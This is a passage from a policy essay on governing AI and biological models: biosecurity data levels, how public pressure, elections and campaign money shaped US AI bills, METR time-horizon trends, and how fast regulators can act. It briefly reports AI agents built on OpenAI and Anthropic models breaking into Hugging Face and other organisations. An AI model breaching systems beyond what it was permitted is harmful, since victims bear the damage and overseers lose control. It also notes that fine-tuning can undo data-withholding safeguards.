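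Some evidence suggests that withholding training data works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model then performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people. ESM3, a protein model, also got worse at viral tasks when its developers excluded viral proteins.

But some of the paper's contributors also showed that the gap can be closed again. They gave Evo 2 further training on viruses that infect people and measured its perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a sequence it has not seen. For a sequence of N letters,

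perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the letter that actually came next. A model that guesses evenly among the four letters of DNA scores 4, and a perfect one scores 1. After the extra training Evo 2 had lower perplexity on human viruses that it had never seen, and it was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out of a model that anyone can download is therefore a weak safeguard if anyone can also download the data.

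Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what they could teach a model.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or avoid detection |
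| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, harmful, or resistant to immunity and treatment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains |

BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone. Restrictions would get stricter at each level above that, from logging who uses the data to keeping the most sensitive kinds in secure computing environments. Researchers would run their code in these environments and take out only results that someone had checked. They could train models there, but could not take out the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already use patient records in a similar way, though not to train large AI models.

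The proposal applies only to newly created data, because nobody can recall sequences that laboratories worldwide have already downloaded. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. Bloomfield and colleagues also think that good control of the data would make it safer to release biological models openly, so some researchers would benefit from the controls.

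The proposal's main scientific weakness is its assumption, which the paper acknowledges, that a model cannot work out what a virus does from sequences alone. The upper levels therefore consist mostly of measurements of what a virus does, such as how tightly it binds to human cells. Some existing models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce. If larger models can do the same for transmissibility, restricting the measurements will achieve much less, because most of the sequences are already public.

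Still, this control fits biology better than AI in general. The measurements in the upper levels come from skilled laboratories, and there are far fewer of these than people who can download a model. About three quarters of human pathogen research in the United States has some federal funding, so a grant condition could cover much of the American data without a new law. The July 2026 policy generally exempts purely computational research and would not do this as written. Foreign laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because anyone could use a single open copy of a dataset.

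## Whether public pressure has changed AI policy

Between 2023 and 2026, advanced AI went from a specialist subject to an issue in American elections. If checks on technology appear only under public pressure, American AI policy should have changed as that pressure grew. So far, most changes have only been proposed in draft bills, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved.

### Warnings and incidents

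In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and several leading computer scientists. No major developer paused, and Congress passed no law in response. The signatories were warning about systems that did not exist yet, and they had no way to penalise companies or politicians who ignored them.

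The next big dispute was over whether states or the federal government should write the rules. In 2025 a tax and spending bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July senators of both parties voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate vote came a year before AI agents started to make headlines by breaking into other companies.

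Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that agents built on its models were responsible. Two days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The victims had to investigate and repair their systems, but none of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. They still qualify as what Thomas Birkland calls focusing events, because they suggested that worse harm was possible.

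The next warnings came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should slow AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would require independent testing, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

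Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so. In 2023, outsiders were demanding a six-month pause. By late 2026, the head of a leading developer was asking for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, and some members of Congress wanted stricter limits than he did.

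### What the polls asked

The most quoted figure on AI and the 2026 midterms comes from an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports the figure and credits NBC. The polling firm SSRS ran the exit polls for news organisations including major television networks and the Associated Press, and questioned tens of thousands of voters. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample.

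The sample was large, but the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter who feared losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Voters could also name several factors. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reported that nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or major, so the 56% did not necessarily choose a candidate because of AI. The tiny margin of error doesn't account for either problem, because it covers only chance differences in who was sampled.

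Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Associated Press reported that 64% of Americans in its September poll with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, thought AI had been developing "too fast". Hashim and colleagues write that voters in a poll for their own newsletter, Transformer, wanted the next president to back a slowdown. These answers show unease, probably a good deal of it, but a legislator can't tell from them how long a delay people would accept or what they would give up for it.

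### Votes against data centres

In November voters in ten states also voted on local limits for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures and found that voters favoured new limits or requirements in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers counted as many as 47 measures.

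The margins were often huge. In Ohio, the north-eastern community of Perry approved restrictions with 87% of the vote, and Piqua voters banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures nationwide.

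Olson thought this kind of public pressure unlikely, but a data centre is an unusually good target for it. Its neighbours bear much of the burden, they already know one another, and few enough people vote in a town for their effort to matter. These conditions don't hold for an engineered epidemic or a runaway AI system.

The voters' reasons were mostly local too. People in Ohio complained about electricity prices, noise, water use and officials' secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Angela Huffman, who leads the advocacy group Farm Action and opposed a data centre in Upper Sandusky, said she was not against AI in general. The most common rule, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Such a cap doesn't affect how a developer tests a model, and the developer can rent computers in another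 town. Enough refusals might slow the industry by making computing scarce, but National Law Review expects them to make existing data centres more valuable, which would benefit their current owners.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Fear of AI may have made people dislike data centres, or a fight over a data centre may have turned them against AI.

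Each worry also has its own remedy. Congress can address electricity bills by changing who pays for new power lines. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, have federal regulators protect ratepayers from data centres' energy costs, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. To address job losses, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining workers. Addressing fears of catastrophe would require testing models and having the power to stop dangerous ones. Congress could therefore satisfy most of the people who voted against data centres without passing any rules on model safety.

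### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms, and people from AI companies helped fund both. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

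| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The table's figures come from NDTV Profit. The win rates are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI.

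Both networks cared most about the Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in which Alex Bores, the architect of New York's frontier AI law, was running. Using federal records, Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million on it, 42% of their primary spending. Bores lost, but the attack on him angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Afterwards the networks largely avoided close contests. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections.

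Brockman's reversal is one of the few individual decisions we can trace to pressure, though that pressure came from his own staff, not the public. Campaign spending did not reliably secure politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI rules that its funders opposed.

Public First makes it harder to test whether public pressure changes policy, because a representative who changed position because of its advertisements would be responding to rich donors, some of them in the industry, as well as to voters. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the money spent against regulation. He favours regulation, so his prediction may partly reflect what he hopes will happen.

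### The retreat from preemption

Preemption gives the best measure of change, because politicians have answered the same question in one proposal after another.

| Date | Proposal or decision | What would happen to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate vote, 99 to 1 | Senators remove a ten-year moratorium |
| December 2025 | Executive order | The Justice Department challenges them, and states with "onerous" ones lose some broadband money |
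| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress sets one "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | States cannot regulate how developers build models for three years |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | States cannot add duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| 19 November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Stronger state laws survive, weaker ones give way |
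| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | States may adopt stronger protections |

By 4 December, none of the three main frontier AI bills would have overridden a stronger state law. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The industry argues for federal preemption on the grounds that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The group's president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel in December that conflicting rules were hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Both points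 are reasonable, but Fiefia's matters more for frontier models, because the duties in these bills fall on a few very large companies that can afford to comply with several states' laws.

Opponents put direct pressure on Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the week she and Obernolte released their draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in her state against a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the freeze in July, and in November she dropped the limit on stronger state laws altogether.

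Organised pressure came before both changes, mainly from advocacy groups and from state legislators protecting their own powers, and much less from ordinary voters. A mass campaign about AI safety itself has barely begun. The group Irreplaceable started one in early December, after the bills had changed, and modelled it on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

The Trump administration has kept trying to weaken state laws without Congress. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. In May, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging Colorado's AI law in court, the state replaced it with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's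 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure from companies and the White House had changed a statute, while their opponents had so far changed only proposals in Congress.

### Other explanations for the change

The agent incidents clearly led to the Kill Switch Act. They explain the retreat from preemption less well, because Trahan and Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act, which still restricted the states, on the same day. Two days may not have been enough time to rewrite it, and more disclosures followed, so the incidents could have had an effect by November. Don Beyer, a SAFE AI Act sponsor, cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings as reasons for urgency, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

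Requests from industry leaders help explain some of what is in the bills. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. But industry requests cannot explain why preemption shrank, because Schruers was still asking for a national standard in December and Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws.

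The change in party control fits the timing of Trahan's revision best. On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan released the revision 16 days later. With an incoming Democratic majority, she needed Obernolte, her Republican co-author, less.

Public anger about AI might have helped cause the turnover, but other causes were probably much bigger. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that economic frustration had driven voters towards the Democrats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. Turnover also doesn't explain why a Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, or why Celeste Maloy, a Republican, sponsored the SAFE AI Act. Maloy said she wanted to leave room for Utah to set its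 own safeguards. She also had local political reasons, since Fiefia had just beaten a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Public First had also backed her campaign.

The scandal at Nvidia came too late to have started any of this. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company later blacklisted over chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, then returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The scandal strengthened a push in both parties for tighter controls on chip exports, a separate issue from state safety laws. It may still help other AI bills, much as the thalidomide scandal, which was about safety, helped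 a law about whether medicines worked. Senator Elizabeth Warren has already used Huang's conduct to argue that Congress should regulate AI companies.

The most likely explanation is that state officials and advocacy groups made preemption politically risky for Democrats, and the election then allowed Trahan to drop most of it. The incidents probably made everyone more willing to act, but we can't tell from the sequence of drafts by how much.

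### What would show that pressure was the cause

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier AI models. Eleven bills from the June package cleared a House committee over the summer, but they did not include the package's frontier safety rules, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In December the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, and reported that Trump, who prefers "self-policing", bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

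The president's opposition makes a bill harder to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat were filled and everyone voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. If that many Republicans defied their own president on AI, party turnover alone could not explain the result.

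A comparison within one party would help sooner. Suppose that in June, 40% of House Democrats opposed overriding stronger state laws, both in districts that later voted on data centres and in the rest. By the following spring, opposition has risen to 80% in the districts that voted and 60% in the others. A party-wide shift would account for 20 points of the rise in the districts that voted, and the other 20 might be the effect of local pressure. Researchers would also have to check that opposition was changing at the same rate in both groups before the election, because places that hold such votes may already have been more hostile to AI companies.

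Good evidence could also come from people who witnessed the deliberations, as Jerome Wiesner did before the test-ban treaty. Trahan's staff know whether the advertisements, the state legislators' letter, the July incidents or the election result mattered most to her. Their notes or later testimony could settle that question, which can't be answered from the dates alone.

The content of any eventual law will also help show whether public pressure mattered. If Congress passes only the audits and disclosures that the large developers already accept, their consent would be enough to explain the law. If Congress instead passes a law they fought, one that requires government testing before a model is used internally and gives the government real power to delay that use, the law would be much harder to explain without fear of voters.

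## How fast law moves and how fast the technology moves

A law strong enough to delay AI development would not take effect right away. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, most duties would begin only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. How much it matters depends on how far AI models improve in that time, which researchers can roughly estimate.

### Months from proposal to enforcement

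The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, about 63 months later. The proposal became outdated in the meantime. It covered only AI built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). ChatGPT was released 19 months after the proposal and 44 months before the rules became enforceable. Negotiators were still disagreeing about the most capable models in the final weeks of talks in December 2023.

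Even after Congress gives them authority, American agencies often take years to write a rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 significant rules had taken about four years on average to write, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that federal workplace safety standards issued over three decades had taken more than seven years on average. Sixteen rules is a small sample, and safety standards are notoriously slow, but neither average includes the time Congress needs to pass the underlying law.

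Congress can spend a long time just deciding which committees should review a bill. The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills, one for each subject. Saxena reported that Obernolte called the result "a frustratingly slow process". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Some governments move faster. China's first binding rules on generative AI took nine months.

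### METR's time horizon

METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, called the time horizon. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly software and research work. The model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

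P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks but only 20% of tasks that take a person 32 hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. A reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. It notes that this range is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

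During 2026 the best models became too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks then in use. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). If a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR has too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% was possible.

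When something doubles every four months, overstating it by 30% amounts to only about two months of progress. A mistake about the doubling time matters much more, because its effect grows with every month of delay.

In November METR researchers introduced much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

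### How much models improve during a delay

If the horizon doubles every d months, a delay of m months multiplies it by

2^(m/d)

In eighteen months, something that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 23, and something that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 6.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
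| SAFE AI Act's main duties, 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| Average federal rule in the 2009 sample, 48 months | about 120 times | about 4,100 times |

If models could do one working week of work at the start of the SAFE AI Act's delay, they would be able to do about six weeks of work by the end of it at the slower rate, or more than five months of work at the faster rate. By the time developers had to comply with the law, their systems would be much more capable than the ones they had when they began preparing for it.

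The bottom right-hand figure is not a forecast. It would turn a week's work into about 80 years' work, and the trend need not continue that long. In the reanalysis, four reasonable curves fitted METR's past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Progress could also speed up. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. But they warned that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. They gave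 little weight to employees' guesses about how much faster they personally worked, which ran as high as twelve times.

### Longer tasks and greater danger

The horizon figure describes tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which is one reason a horizon 23 times as long does not make a model 23 times as dangerous.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at its real research work. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's curve to them, the agents' horizon rose from a little under an hour in March to about 2.4 hours in October. It doubled every five months, close to METR's rate, but was still far shorter than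 a working week.

By the same rough calculation, the agents could complete tasks of about 13 minutes 80% of the time in March, and tasks of about 17 minutes in October. This involves some guesswork, since none of the tasks were that short. Still, it fits Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliable performance on real work is improving much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks predict.

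Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research tasks. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model might complete a month-long programming task and still be unable to choose a sensible experiment. Making an engineered virus also requires laboratory work, which software horizons don't measure.

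But short or unreliable work can be dangerous. Finding one critical WordPress flaw took only six hours. A system that fails four times out of five, which a hospital couldn't use, may still be useful to a hacker who can keep trying. Five independent attempts with a 20% chance each give the hacker a 67% chance of getting in at least once. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable warning that a rule may need revision, but a poor trigger for the rule itself. Legislators would do better to use tests of particular abilities, such as breaking into a protected network.

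### DNA got cheap, then stopped getting much cheaper

At laboratories funded by the National Human Genome Research Institute, a US agency, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 four years later. It halved roughly every five months, about as fast as AI time horizons now double. The decline then slowed, and the cost was still over $1,000 in late 2015 and about $500 in 2022. Manufacturers have since advertised genomes for $200 or less, though their prices usually cover only the chemicals.

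Gene synthesis, which writes DNA, cost more than $10 a letter around 2000 and less than 10 cents by the late 2010s, so the price of a 1,000-letter gene fell from over $10,000 to under $100. The price halved about every two and a half years, much more slowly than the price of sequencing, which reads DNA, fell at its fastest. List prices for synthesis have fallen little since.

Part of the reason is that most suppliers build a DNA strand one letter at a time, and each addition sometimes fails. If 99.5% of additions succeed, only about 37% of 200-letter strands come out complete (0.995²⁰⁰). Longer genes have to be assembled from short pieces and checked for mistakes, even if the letters get cheaper.

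The pacing problem is therefore a weak excuse for the slow progress of DNA screening. Officials did not revise their guidance for 13 years, and for much of that time the price of synthetic DNA hardly changed. Better assembly methods and AI design tools have changed what customers can do with the DNA more quickly, so screening rules need to keep up with those advances more than with the price.

### When governments act in days

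Some officials can impose binding rules quickly, because a legislature gave them the power before they needed it.

A 1984 law lets the US Attorney General temporarily put a drug in the most restrictive legal category to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The government has to give only 30 days' notice, while the ordinary process requires a medical and scientific evaluation and can take years. Traffickers had been altering the fentanyl molecule to make drugs that the law didn't list by name. In December 2017 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave notice that it would ban a class of chemicals related to fentanyl, including ones nobody had yet made, and the ban took effect 39 days later.

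A ban on unstudied substances is bound to include some harmless or useful ones, and it makes them harder to study. It can also outlast the emergency. Congress kept extending the fentanyl order, then made the ban permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began. But even a month's notice can give people time to get a mistake corrected. In 2016 the DEA announced an emergency ban on the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain, and withdrew it within weeks after users and members of Congress objected.

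Aviation regulators can act faster still. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March. The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, 20 months later, and Boeing put its losses at around $20 billion.

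Three days is fast only if counted from the second crash. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft then, but it instead reminded pilots of an emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came four months later.

The Commerce Department can issue export rules without asking for public comment first, so exporters and others outside the government have no chance to correct a rule before it is issued. Its October 2022 controls on advanced chips took full effect within two weeks of publication. Nvidia then sold China modified chips that fell just outside the limits, and Commerce took a year to tighten the limits. The interim rule against renting restricted chips abroad came in November 2026, 49 months after the original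 controls.

In each case, officials already had legal authority and knew exactly what to stop. The long delays came from deciding whether to act. An emergency power over AI would shorten the legal procedure, but officials could still hesitate for four months, as the FAA did while the evidence was disputed and a large company promised a fix.

### Making law faster

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would start long before the bill's other duties. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that such a power is worth little unless officials know what evidence triggers it, who may give the order, and whether anyone has tested the shutdown. The FAA knew how to stop an aeroplane from taking off, but an AI model may be running in dozens of data centres, with hospitals among its customers. A rehearsal would show what else would stop working if the model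 were shut down.

Emergency powers deal with sudden danger, but for gradual change, legislators can let regulators update the technical parts of a law. In the European Union, the Commission can amend parts of some laws through "delegated acts", which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. The AI Act lets the Commission use these acts to change the computing threshold for the most capable models. Verfassungsblog acknowledges the drawback that officials make decisions without elected representatives actively approving them, but points out that the representatives can take the power back.

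A fixed review date takes almost no effort to set and deals with neglect, the main problem with DNA guidance. But the interval has to suit the technology. A review every two years would have been more than enough for DNA prices after 2015, whereas for AI two years would be six doublings at the faster rate.

None of this helps with the Collingridge dilemma, because regulators may still not know what to require. Some people in the industry now want more time for the research needed to find out.

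### Slowing the technology

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of ability are developed in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes doing this partly through a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

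Suppose each new model takes four months to build with its predecessor's help and doubles the time horizon. A three-month wait would stretch the cycle to seven months, so the time horizon would grow about 6-fold over 18 months instead of 23-fold. The wait could hardly slow growth more than this, because researchers would keep working with older models in the meantime.

Amodei would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits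 on AI development* reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, measured here on text rather than DNA, but he did not suggest a starting value either.

One advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it during training, before the model can do much. But the score depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on a text and keep it out of their training data. Later training can also make a model much better at programming while barely changing its perplexity on ordinary text.

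### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A shared limit needs some way to catch a company that ignores it. In Scientific American, Anthropic cited the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said the leading developers would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company meant it.

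Inspectors could count missiles and watch factory gates. They could probably also find the largest data centres, because these need tens of thousands of chips and as much power as a city. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers, and better algorithms don't need a new building. A waiting period is even harder to check, because only people inside the company can see whether a new model is helping with research.

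METR's inspection of Anthropic is a discouraging precedent, even though Anthropic invited it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR says much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. If an invited inspector cannot publish the evidence, a rival government would have to trust the result or send its own inspectors, and Anthropic would presumably show them less.

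Competition limits how long developers will wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The article also notes that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks therefore uses up a noticeable part of any lead it has.

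If the United States were nine months ahead of China and halved its pace while China continued at full speed, the lead would disappear in 18 months. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they learn partly from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If that reduced China's pace by a quarter, the lead would last three years. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it would probably shrink as Chinese research became more independent. It therefore seems that the United States could slow down briefly and keep its lead, but a long slowdown would need China's agreement.

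Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator, and that Amodei does not explain who would restrain the officials with the power to stop a model. The same objection applies to emergency powers. A speed limit leaves officials less room to punish a particular company, because legislators can set it in advance for every developer.

Any legal limit on the pace of AI also has to get through a slow legislature. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks limits must be in place within about nine months, because AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. That date is early, given how badly models did at designing METR's evaluations. He expects California to act before Congress. In November the state published recommendations that would let it cap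 the computing power a company devotes to AI-run AI research. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make a statute take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both.
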